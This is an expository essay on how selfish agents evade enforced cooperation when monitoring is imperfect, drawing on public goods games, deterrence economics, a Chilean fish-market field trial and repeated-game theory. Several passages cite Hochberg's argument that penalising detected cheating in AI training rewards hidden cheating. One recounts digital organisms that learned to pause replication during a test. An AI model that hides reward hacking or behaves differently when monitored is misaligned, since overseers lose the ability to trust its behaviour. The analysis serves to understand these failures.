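# How selfish agents evade enforced cooperation when monitoring is imperfect

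## What is enforced cooperation, and what does it mean to evade it?

Enforced cooperation is cooperation that members of a group maintain because someone detects violations and punishes or blocks them. Tax collection and catch limits in a shared fishery both work this way. In biology, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, surveyed cooperative systems from genomes to partnerships between species and found mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour at every level. These mechanisms target free riders, agents that take a share of a common benefit without helping to produce it. Policing is any activity, by members or by an institution, that detects and suppresses free riding.

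Policing may favor evaders, which are free riders that enforcers sanction less often than ordinary ones. Enforcers remove the free riders they can see, but the benefit those free riders were taking is still available to the ones they can't see. If evaders do better than members who comply, cheats could become common even in a group that polices itself diligently. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2026) makes this argument about training AI systems, where a penalty on detected cheating leaves the reward for undetected cheating in place. The argument holds only if the burden of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating still brings a greater benefit than honest work. Where honest work brings the greater benefit, Hochberg's model predicts that the penalty works as intended.

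### The public goods game

Economists study free riding with the public goods game. In the classroom version of CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, four players each hold 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into a common project. Every token put in produces 1.6 tokens, which the four players split equally, so each of them receives 0.4 of a token for every token that anyone contributes. A player's income in a round is:

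(20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of the group)

If each player either contributes everything or keeps everything, the incomes are as follows.

| What the players do | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – |
| Three contribute, one keeps | 24 | 44 |
| One contributes, three keep | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player who contributes 20 tokens gets 8 of them back and so loses 12, whatever the others do. Each of the other three players gains 8. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep their tokens, although each player would end up with 32 if all four contributed 20 and only 20 if nobody contributed.

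Enforcement adds a norm, monitoring and sanctions to this game. A norm is a shared rule about what members should do, here that everyone contributes all 20 tokens. Monitoring is how enforcers learn who followed the norm, and a sanction is a penalty they impose on someone they believe broke it. Monitoring is imperfect when enforcers see only a noisy or partial sign of what each agent did. In the CORE Econ game, for example, players learn the group's total but not what each person contributed. A player who put in 20 tokens and sees a total of 60 knows that the other three held back 20 between them. One of them may have kept all 20, or two may have kept 10 each.

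Two probabilities measure how accurately enforcers punish. The sanction rate, p, is the probability that they punish a violator, and the false-sanction rate, q, is the probability that they punish a compliant agent by mistake. Suppose a group of four fines one member at random whenever total contributions fall short. If there is one free rider, p and q are both 1/4, because each contributor is as likely to be fined as the free rider.

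### When is cooperation stable?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single-round public goods game with no sanctions, the only equilibrium is for everybody to keep everything. A fine of more than 12 tokens would make full contribution an equilibrium too if it always fell on the right player. A less reliable fine would have to be larger.

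An equilibrium can be unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example with two strategies, in which paired players earn 2 each if both play the first strategy and 1 each otherwise. A population that plays only the second strategy is in equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still earns 1. But that player also loses nothing by switching, and once there are a few switchers, they can meet one another, earn 2, and spread.

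For that reason evolutionary game theorists study invasion, which happens when a rare type spreads because it does better than the common type. Suppose a large population of contributors plays the public goods game in random groups of four. A rare free rider is nearly always grouped with three contributors and earns 44, while the typical contributor, whose group contains no free rider, earns 32. If players imitate those who earn more, or if higher earners leave more offspring, free riding invades. A rare contributor cannot invade a population of free riders, because it earns 8 while the typical free rider earns 20.

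Formally, let σ be the common strategy, μ a rare one, and ε the share of the population that plays μ. Then σ has an invasion barrier if there is some threshold such that, for every other strategy μ and every ε below the threshold, σ earns strictly more than μ in the mixed population. Cooperation is stable if no rare non-cooperating type under consideration can invade.

Whether cooperation is stable depends on which strategies are under consideration. In a model that contains only contributors and ordinary free riders, a high enough sanction rate can make cooperation stable. Adding a third type that enforcers catch half as often may make that cooperation collapse, even though the fine and the enforcers are the same. A finding that punishment stabilises cooperation therefore covers only the types of cheat that the modeller or experimenter allowed.

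### Who sanctions, and at what point

Sanctions can come from peers or from institutions. In the peer version, any player may give up some tokens to take tokens from another. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* reports that researchers typically define punishment this way, as accepting a loss to impose a loss on someone who failed to cooperate. In the institutional version, members delegate punishment to a body that acts for them. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* points out that most laboratory studies have left the decision to punish to individuals, so their results do not necessarily apply to courts or inspectorates. *Sanctions as honest signals* lists several problems with peer punishment, including why anyone would accept the loss and what stops people from punishing out of spite.

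The distinction between deterrence and prevention matters more for evasion. Deterrence makes a violation unprofitable by punishing it afterwards, while prevention makes it impossible or blocks it before it takes effect. Ågren and colleagues describe deterrence by fig trees, which abort a fruit if a wasp has laid eggs in it without pollinating the fig. Some flowers rely on prevention, with a shape that lets pollinators reach the nectar but keeps robbers out.

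Exclusion can punish free riding or remove the gain from it. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* treats ostracism as a form of punishment, alongside fines. But if the four players could shut a free rider out before dividing the product, the free rider would be left with 20 tokens, and the three contributors would split 96 and have 32 each. Free riding would bring in nothing extra, so no fine would be needed. This works only if the players know whom to shut out, so imperfect monitoring weakens it too. Collecting the 20 tokens before players receive them would avoid that problem, because there would be no violation to detect.

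Hochberg's model supports this difference. When the designer removes the reward for all cheating, detected or not, agents gain nothing by concealing it. Hochberg acknowledges, however, that designers tend to repair the flaws their monitors reveal. Prevention that relies on detection to find flaws can still favour agents who exploit the ones it misses.

The biologists Engelhardt and Taborsky argued that "enforcement" should mean only manipulation by force, because harming a partner is fundamentally different from offering it incentives. Ågren, Davies and Foster answered in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful* that a host can favour its cooperative microbes by feeding them or by poisoning their rivals, with the same evolutionary result. That seems right if the question is whether cooperation evolves. Cheats also seem to have a similar incentive to hide in both cases, since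 they can gain by passing for cooperators whether that gets them extra food or lets them avoid poison.

### Three routes of evasion

The most obvious way to escape a sanction is to avoid detection. Defectors may disguise what they do as cooperation, and *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) notes that cooperators work to have their behaviour recognised to avoid unfair punishment. Disguise usually requires giving something up. Ibrahim (2022), in *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms*, calls this "pay for the escape" and gives an example from a simulated population that harvests a shared resource. A greedy agent takes 13 units a turn, and punishers notice it 75% of the time. If it took 12 units and punishers then noticed it only 60% of the time, it would give up about 8% of its harvest and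 raise a punisher's chance of missing it from 25% to 40%. Ibrahim concludes that cheats of this kind can take over, but the result depends on how much a smaller harvest reduces detection, which Ibrahim assumed and the simulation does not test.

An evader can also act openly and target the enforcers. Witnesses who fear retaliation stop talking to the police, and *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation* observes that such fear may be strong enough to undermine enforcement altogether. A subtler variant is capture, where the free rider comes to hold the power to enforce. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, start from the concern that anyone strong enough to punish non-cooperators is probably strong enough to take resources from their clients and do nothing in return. In their model, enforcers can prevent this by tracking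 one another's reputations and sanctioning those who shirk.

Selfish agents can also escape enforcement in places and times it does not reach. One example is the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself within the genomes of fruit flies. Flies from lines that have lived with the element carry small RNA molecules that silence it, and mothers pass these on in their eggs. When a male with the element mates with a female whose line has never had it, the offspring inherit the element but none of the silencing RNA, so the element copies itself unchecked. Ågren and colleagues report that American fly populations evolved the ability to silence it in less than 40 years.

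Hochberg recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, and eliminated any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause replication while it ran. Ofria contained them only by tracking replication rates along each lineage, which extended the monitoring to the environment where the organisms lived.

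These routes can overlap, and the digital organisms arguably took two of them at once. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A more accurate detector helps against disguise, but it does little when witnesses are afraid and nothing where nobody has installed one.

### Selfishness without intentions

Neither the P element nor a program that pauses during a test intends anything. Biologists call behaviour selfish or altruistic according to its consequences for reproduction, not its motives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, so bees and tumour cells can count as cheats. Bonato, Dadda and Castiello (2025), in *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa*, describe free riding in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which has no nervous system. When food runs out, its amoebae gather into a stalk topped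 with spores. The stalk cells die and the spores survive. Some cells contribute more than their share of the spores and avoid becoming stalk.

Ågren and colleagues make the definition exact. A trait z is selfish if, without enforcement, a little more of it raises its bearer's fitness and lowers the fitness of others. In the public goods game, let z be the number of tokens a player holds back. Each token held back raises that player's income by 0.6 and lowers everyone else's by 0.4, so z qualifies, and nobody has to ask what the player was thinking. The selfishness that one agent experiences from its partners is then

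y = Σ βᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the selfishness of partner i and βᵢ is how strongly the agent interacts with that partner. Enforcement is whatever the agent does that brings y down. It can lower the β of selfish partners by avoiding them, or it can lower z itself by changing how partners behave.

The same accounting applies to transposons, which are DNA sequences that copy themselves within a host's genome. Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026), in *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, modelled a kind that shares its copying machinery. Any member of the family can use the enzyme that one member encodes, so in a genome with n copies an element gets back only 1/n of its own copying effort. Similarly, the token players get back 0.4 of what they put in. In one simulation, 9% of the elements ended up contributing nothing, while the rest of the family went on copying them.

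### Choice, learning and selection

Evasion can spread by choice. A person who understands the rules can work out where inspectors do not go and go there on the first day, without any history of failed attempts. This choice depends on what the person expects, so a threatened fine that nobody ever has to pay can keep people honest if they believe the threat.

Selection needs no such understanding, and an empty threat has no effect on it. All that counts is which types leave more copies. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) puts it, evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection intersect, and the medium makes no difference. It can be cultural, when people copy the habits of successful neighbours. The standard description is the replicator equation,

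dx/dt = x(W − W̄)/W̄

where x is a type's share of the population, W its average success and W̄ the average success of everyone. Because growth is proportional to x, a rare evader is easy to overlook. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is an evader and the ratio of evaders to everyone else doubles each generation. After six generations evaders still make up less than 1% of the population; after fourteen they are the majority. A policing scheme could look like a success for quite a while.

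Selection also acts on how much evasion harms the evader. In primates, some L1 transposons have lost the stretch of DNA where a silencing protein binds, and so escaped it. Davies and colleagues note that the loss also made these transposons less active. In their model of elements that copy only themselves, the outcome depended on how the host suppressed them. When the host blocked an element's activity at the source, elements evolved to be more active, hosts evolved stronger suppression, and the burden of suppression eventually drove the hosts extinct. When the host instead destroyed the element's products, each successful copy required more from the element, and the escalation stopped.

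Learning falls in between. An agent tries out different behaviours and repeats those that were rewarded, so evasive habits can take hold within a single lifetime, even if the agent doesn't understand why they work. Hochberg points out that simple models of reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to reward, converge on the replicator equation. The likeness is limited, because mutation does not produce useful variants more often because they are useful, while the usual methods for training AI systems push behaviour towards higher expected reward, so a penalty can create ways of evading the monitor that were not there before.

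## How much detection does it take to make cheating unprofitable?

An agent that complies pays the cost of compliance, c, and runs some risk that enforcers will fine it by mistake. If the fine is F and the false-sanction rate is q, its expected loss is c + qF. A plain cheat, meaning a free rider that makes no effort to hide, saves c but pays the fine with probability p, so its expected loss is pF. Complying is cheaper when c + qF < pF, which rearranges to

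(p − q)F > c

In the four-player public goods game, c is 12 because a player who puts in 20 tokens gets only 8 back. Suppose the fine is 40 tokens, and enforcers catch half of the plain cheats but also fine 5% of contributors. A contributor expects to lose 12 + 2 = 14 tokens and a plain cheat expects to lose 20, so plain cheating is unprofitable. At that fine and error rate, any sanction rate above 35% for plain cheats would be enough.

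False sanctions weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do, because only the difference between p and q matters. If a member is equally likely to be fined whether or not it complies, no fine, however large, gives it a reason to comply. The condition assumes that the agents meet only once and care only about their average loss. Agents who expect to meet again may have other reasons to cooperate.

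### Certainty and severity

The economics of deterrence starts from a similar comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from putting their time and resources to other uses. With Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment and U for how much the offender values a given income, the expected value of offending is

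pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

An offender who is indifferent to risk expects to gain Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the offense, p is the chance of being caught and fined, and f is the fine. A 50% chance of losing 40 therefore deters him as much as a 25% chance of losing 80. Detection takes police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders were indifferent to risk, society would lose least by letting p fall almost to zero and making the fine enormous.

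People with experience of the courts tend to believe the opposite, that a change in the chance of conviction matters more than a change in the punishment. Becker showed that this is true only for offenders who like risk. Someone who enjoys a gamble would rather face the 25% chance of losing 80, so the more certain punishment deters that person more.

Later evidence from criminal justice mostly favours certainty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that studies of police presence consistently report a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In one, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. In another, Californians who faced a very long sentence for a third serious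 offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. The other three found no deterrent effect. One of these looked at young men who reached the age at which adult courts would try them. On average, they thought the chance of jail for car theft had risen by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters people, perhaps because someone who is arrested can lose their job or their family's respect, whatever the court decides later. But apprehension only deters if it leads to something unpleasant, as it did for the people who owed fines. Punishment can also increase crime. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) lists 13 ways punishment might change behaviour, 8 of which encourage offending, though the evidence for many of the 13 is inconclusive.

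Laboratory experiments give less support to the view that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012) found that raising the penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the probability of punishment, and Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the results of experiments on cheating as mixed. Becker's theory predicts Friesen's result if the participants disliked risk. The two bodies of evidence may also cover different ranges of severity. Lengthening a prison sentence from fourteen years to fifteen may add little deterrence, whereas doubling a small laboratory fine could easily change a participant's behaviour.

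Certainty and severity also interact, which most research has missed, according to Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025). In the condition above, adding 10 tokens to the fine adds 10(p − q) to the expected penalty for cheating, which is 4.5 tokens when p − q is 0.45 and half a token when it is 0.05. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a policy brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, reports that American police often clear fewer than 15% of property crimes. If 15% of violators paid a penalty and no innocent person did, the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the gain from the offence to make it unprofitable.

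### When evasion pays

Becker's offenders take the chance of conviction as given. In practice, as Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out, law enforcement is half a matter of what violators do to avoid getting caught. Suppose that an evader can pay k to lower its sanction rate from p to e. Its expected loss is k + eF, and it does better than a compliant agent when

c − k > (e − q)F

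The left side is what the evader saves by hiding instead of complying. The right side is how much more the evader expects to pay in fines than a compliant agent does.

Suppose hiding costs 4 tokens and reduces the chance of being sanctioned from 50% to 10%. With a fine of 40 tokens, an evader expects to lose 8 tokens (4 for hiding and 4 in expected fines), compared with 14 for a contributor and 20 for a plain cheat. The fine makes plain cheating unprofitable, but cheating and hiding it still loses less than contributing. The table gives the expected losses at other fines.

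| Fine | Compliant agent | Plain cheat | Evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| 160 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 | 22 | 100 | 24 |

Plain cheating is best if the fine is below 10, evading is best between 10 and 160, and compliance is best only above 160. If nobody could hide, a fine of 27 would be enough to make compliance the best choice.

Honest members sometimes pay the larger fine too. Raising it from 40 to 160 raises a contributor's expected loss from false sanctions from 2 tokens to 8. Full cooperation in this game gives each player 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes, so at a fine of 240 false sanctions would cancel the whole benefit of cooperating (unless the group returned the money to its members). Only fines between 160 and 240 would therefore deter evasion and still leave members better off than if nobody contributed.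 If evaders were slightly better at hiding, with a sanction rate of 8%, deterring them would take a fine of about 267, which is above that range.

If e is no higher than q and k is less than c, no fine can make evasion unprofitable. The evader saves something by not complying and expects to pay no more in fines than a compliant agent. If e is below q, a larger fine even increases the evader's advantage. Enforcers could sanction cheats less often than honest members if they judge by appearances and cheats work harder to look compliant.

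### How punishing visible cheats favours evaders

Without a fine, hiding wastes 4 tokens, so plain cheats earn more than evaders. With a fine of 40, evaders earn the most of the three types and plain cheats earn the least. If agents then copy whoever is doing well, or leave offspring in proportion to their income, evaders take over.

Enforcers who judge by their own records could mistake the spread of evasion for success. In a population of 1,000 plain cheats, enforcers who catch half of them impose 500 fines a round. Once evaders have replaced the plain cheats, the enforcers impose 100, although contributions have not risen. Similarly, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais models crime where offenders can invest in avoiding detection, and finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crime.

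A high enough hiding cost, k, prevents the takeover. At a fine of 40, complying is cheaper than evading once hiding costs more than 10 tokens. The same fine would also be enough if enforcers caught more than 25% of evaders instead of 10%. Catching more plain cheats would make no difference to evaders if their own sanction rate stayed at 10%.

These figures hold k and e fixed, which probably makes large fines look more effective than they are. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of detection, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Suppose an evader could pay 8 tokens instead of 4 to cut its sanction rate to 5%. At a fine of 40 this isn't worth doing, because its expected loss would rise from 8 to 10. At a fine of 160 its expected loss would be 16, still less than a contributor's 20. Both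 would then have the same sanction rate, so raising the fine further would increase their losses equally and leave the evader's advantage unchanged. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied similar reasoning to price-fixing cartels. In their model a higher fine can lead cartels to overcharge customers by more, but only if a leniency programme is in force.

One alternative is to punish the hiding itself. In the example, an extra fine of just over 60 tokens for concealment would deter evaders at the original fine of 40, and contributors would lose no more than before, provided that enforcers never mistook honest conduct for concealment. In an earlier version of the same article, Sanchirico (2005) objects that such penalties discourage hiding but also encourage people to conceal more carefully whatever hiding they still do. Sanchirico would rather make concealment less cost-effective, for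 example through investigations that exploit how easily accomplices turn on each other. Here, that means raising the k an evader has to pay for a given e. This seems better where it is possible, because it doesn't depend on catching the people who hide best.

### A field test with fish sellers

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the fisheries authority to randomise its inspections across 106 groups of market vendors. Inspectors who found illegal hake confiscated it and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent mystery shoppers to ask for hake, even if none was visible.

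The shoppers found that vendors evaded the ban in two ways. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban, which inspectors treated more leniently. Both methods make the hake harder to sell, because customers don't see hidden fish and prefer fresh fish to frozen.

Where inspections were the only measure, they reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. With hidden and "frozen" hake included, the estimated fall was 13 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, so it can't show on its own how much of the trade vendors concealed. The shoppers did, however, catch some vendors hiding fish.

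The timing of inspections made a clearer difference. Predictable visits reduced sales of all kinds by an estimated 6 points, and unpredictable visits by 19. Frequent visits seemed to do less than infrequent ones (7 points against 16), but that difference could be chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's explanation is that vendors also learn from each visit where inspectors don't look. In their model, hiding can be profitable only if the share of fines it avoids is greater than its cost as a share of the profit from selling. Vendors reach that point sooner when visits are frequent. In the simulations, frequent inspections worked better at first, then worse for a while, and better again in the long run.

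### Overload and recovery

So far p and q have been fixed, but they often depend on how many agents cheat. In the earlier example, a group of four fines a random member when contributions fall short. If the other three contribute, free riding raises a member's chance of being fined from 0 to 1/4, so a fine above 48 tokens deters it. If one of the others is already free riding, someone will be fined anyway, and each member's chance is 1/4 whether or not it contributes, so no fine is large enough to deter free riding.

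Limited capacity has a similar effect on a larger scale. Becker measured the output of police and courts by the number of convictions, which is the sanction rate multiplied by the number of offences. If that output can't grow, the sanction rate falls as offences rise. Suppose enforcers can sanction only 30 violators a round, the fine is 40 tokens, and no one is sanctioned by mistake. With 50 violators, each has a 60% chance of a fine and expects to lose 24 tokens, twice the cost of complying. With 200 violators, the chance falls to 15% and the expected loss to 6 tokens, half the cost of complying.

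The break-even point is 100 violators, where the expected fine is 12. Cheating is unprofitable and dies out when there are fewer violators than that, but once there are more, it becomes profitable and each new cheat lowers the risk for the rest. A group with 90 violators would therefore recover by itself, but adding 20 more could make it collapse under the same rules and enforcers.

Getting cooperation back is much harder than keeping it. With 50 violators, a fine above 20 makes compliance the better choice. If all the members of a group of 1,000 are cheating, the same enforcers can sanction only 3% of them a round, so the fine would have to be above 400. Or the group could keep the fine at 40 if it had enough enforcers to sanction more than 300 violators a round.

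Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, found the same asymmetry where members do the punishing themselves. Hysteresis means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In their model, players in groups of five contribute one unit or nothing, and the group multiplies the total by r and shares it equally. Cooperators punish defectors with probability π. If D is the share of defectors in the population, the advantage of cooperating is

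r/5 − 1 + βπ(1 − D) − γπD

The first part, r/5 − 1, is what a player gains or loses by contributing one unit. The β term is the fine a cooperator avoids, which shrinks as defectors replace the players who would have imposed it. The γ term is what cooperators spend on punishing, which grows with the number of defectors.

Suppose r is 4, γ is 0.2, and cooperators always punish. With 10% defectors, cooperation has the advantage if β is above about 0.24. With 80% defectors, β has to be above 1.8, more than seven times as high.

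Hintze and Adami also simulated 1,024 players whose tendencies to cooperate and to punish could evolve. They slowly raised and lowered r, the return on contributions, while keeping the strength of punishment fixed. As r fell, cooperation gave way to defection at about 4.15. As r rose again, the population kept defecting well past that value. This lag was much larger when players could punish than when they couldn't. In the model, a cooperating population that a single defector could not invade may still collapse if enough defectors arrive at once, so testing only whether a rare cheat can invade can miss this risk.

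## Can repeated dealings sustain cooperation when actions are seen only through noise?

The agents in the previous section met only once, so someone had to fine them to deter cheating. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with it later. A shop that receives bad goods, for example, can stop ordering from the supplier without going to court.

How well this threat works depends on how much the agents care about later rounds. Game theorists measure this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. An agent with a δ of 0.9 values 10 tokens in the next round as much as 9 tokens now. Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, point out that δ reflects both how patient the agents are and how likely the relationship is to continue.

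### When everyone sees everything

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game similar to the public goods game. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets less than 0. A player gets more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, so players who meet only once both defect.

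If the game has no fixed end and each player sees what the other did, they can agree to cooperate until someone defects and to defect forever after that. A defector gains g once and loses 1 in every later round. Those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), today. With a δ of 0.9 they are worth 9, so the threat deters defection for any gain up to 9.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, any feasible set of payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, when players discount future payoffs, the theorem holds for two players, and for larger groups except in some degenerate games.

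The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. Many outcomes between full cooperation and permanent defection are also equilibria.

### A cartel that sees only prices

People often see results but not actions. In *Repeated Games II*, Levin (2006) gives the example of a firm that chooses how much effort to put into a product. More effort makes high quality more likely, but a careful firm can still make a bad product.

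Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for cartels, in which firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm would earn more by secretly producing above its quota. The firms can't see one another's output, only the market price, which is

price = θ × P(total output)

P falls as output rises, and θ is a random shock to demand that no firm observes. If the price is low, a member may have cheated or customers may have bought less.

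In Green and Porter's model, the firms in a cartel agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed time before returning to their quotas. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. For the quotas to hold, the extra profit from producing slightly more must exactly balance the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

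No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that, but price wars still break out when low demand pushes prices down. If the firms ignored low prices, any of them could overproduce without risk and the quotas would collapse. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by being the only one to restrict output.

In Green and Porter's model, sudden falls in price followed by recoveries keep a cartel together. Economists had usually read such episodes as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or that its members were fighting off a newcomer. Green and Porter illustrate the model with an industry where the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. Green and Porter report that Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s were close to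 these figures. The estimates fit the model, but prices might look much the same if some of the wars had followed real cheating.

Some cartels don't need price wars. If firms divide a market into territories, each firm would quickly notice a rival selling in its own, so nobody tries it and nobody has to retaliate.

### What false alarms cost

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large these losses can be. Suppose the players no longer see each other's actions, but both see a signal after each round. The signal is good with probability a if both cooperated and with a lower probability, b, if one defected. They cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

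Let V be the average payoff per round that the players expect while they are cooperating, with later rounds counting for less, so that endless cooperation would be worth 1. The current round has a weight of 1 − δ and the future has a weight of δ. With probability a, cooperation continues and is worth V again. Otherwise the future is worth 0. So

V = (1 − δ) + δaV, which gives V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δa)

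A player who defects once gets 1 + g now, but cooperation then continues only with probability b. That player expects (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δbV. Defecting doesn't pay if this is no more than V, which rearranges to

δ(a − b)/(1 − δa) ≥ g

With δ = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the value of cooperating is 0.69, and the threat deters gains of up to 2.79. The players lose almost a third of the value of cooperation even though neither cheats, because the signal is bad by chance in 5% of rounds.

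Now suppose one player finds a way to defect that still produces a good signal 93% of the time. The same threat deters this player only if the gain from defecting is at most 0.12. If g is 1, a player who defected without hiding it would lose overall, but one who hid it would profit as long as hiding reduced the gain by less than 0.88.

This is the condition for deterrence from the previous section in a different form. The false-sanction rate q is 1 − a and the sanction rate p is 1 − b, so a − b equals p − q. The fine is the future cooperation that a bad signal destroys, which is worth δ/(1 − δa), or about 6.2 rounds of cooperation in this example. Without false alarms it would be worth 9. So false alarms leave the players with less to lose, as well as narrowing the gap between p and q. If ending cooperation is the worst the players can do to each other, they can't raise the fine as a court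 could.

More patience makes the threat stronger, but it doesn't solve the problem.

| δ | Value of cooperating, V | Largest gain deterred, plain cheat (b = 0.5) | Largest gain deterred, evader (b = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 7.49 | 0.33 |

V falls as δ rises because a false alarm will eventually end cooperation, and patient players care more about the long period of defection that follows. However patient the players are, the largest gain that can be deterred never exceeds (a − b)/(1 − a), which is 9 for the plain cheat and 0.4 for the evader.

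The players can do better by returning to cooperation after a limited punishment. If g is 1, four rounds of defection after a bad signal are just enough to deter a plain cheat, and limiting the punishment to that length raises V from 0.69 to 0.87.

They can't avoid the loss entirely, though. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.45, so to deter players from defecting for a gain of 1, each player must lose at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2, after a bad signal. Honest players see a bad signal in 5% of rounds, so they lose about 0.11 a round and V can't exceed 0.89, however patient they are. The evader raises the chance of a bad signal by only 0.02, so the loss after each bad signal would have to be 50. Honest players would then lose 2.5 a round, more than cooperation gives them, so no punishment that falls equally on both players can deter this evader.

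### Working out who cheated

Much of this waste arises because both players suffer for what one of them may have done. If the signals pointed to one player, that player could make amends by cooperating for a few rounds while the other defected. The suspect would still be worse off, but the other player would gain some of what the suspect lost, so less would be wasted.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a method for finding what arrangements like this can achieve. The method takes a set of payoffs and checks whether the players could reach each one by acting in their own interest now, if the signal determined which payoff from the same set they would get from then on. If they can reach every payoff this way, the set is called self-generating, and all its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs of the repeated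 game. This lets us analyze an endless game by studying a single round.

Abreu and colleagues also found solutions with a "bang-bang" property, in which the players' prospects after each signal are at an extreme of what is possible. In the same article, they prove that the set of average payoffs players can sustain never shrinks as the players become more patient. V falls in the table only because the players there never forgive.

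In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that the signals must let players distinguish statistically between deviations by two different players, and between different deviations by the same player. If they do, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation. Van der Schaar and colleagues note that this requires the number of possible signals to be at least the number of actions any two players have between them, minus one. In the prisoner's dilemma that means at least three, so a signal that is only good or bad isn't enough. A group total also fails because it doesn't identify the free rider.

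*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) works through a prisoner's dilemma in which the signal is good 90% of the time if both players cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. With only two signals, the players can't tell who defected, and they fall short of full cooperation however patient they are. They can do slightly better by sometimes defecting at random. A lone defection is hard to notice, but a second one at the same time makes a bad signal very likely, so a player who occasionally defects is more likely to detect the other's defections.

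This trick works only if the players know δ precisely, because later play has to compensate them exactly for the rounds in which they cooperate. Cavounidis and colleagues study players who each see a separate, independent signal and must use strategies that work for every sufficiently high δ. They show that permanent defection is then the only equilibrium in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

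Two signals are enough in some other situations. Van der Schaar and colleagues study players who share a resource that is worth much less when two of them use it at once, so taking turns is efficient. The player whose turn it is already has the outcome it likes best and has no reason to break the rule, so a bad signal points to the players who should have been waiting. The players don't have to be extremely patient, and with two players, patience beyond a certain level makes no new efficient outcomes possible.

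The 1994 theorem takes as given the players' possible actions and the signals each action produces, but an evader may find an action that nobody had considered. If that action produces exactly the same signals as compliance, no amount of patience will deter it. If the signals differ slightly, patience can help, but the players may need a great deal of it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how much. They proved that in any equilibrium

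gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance)

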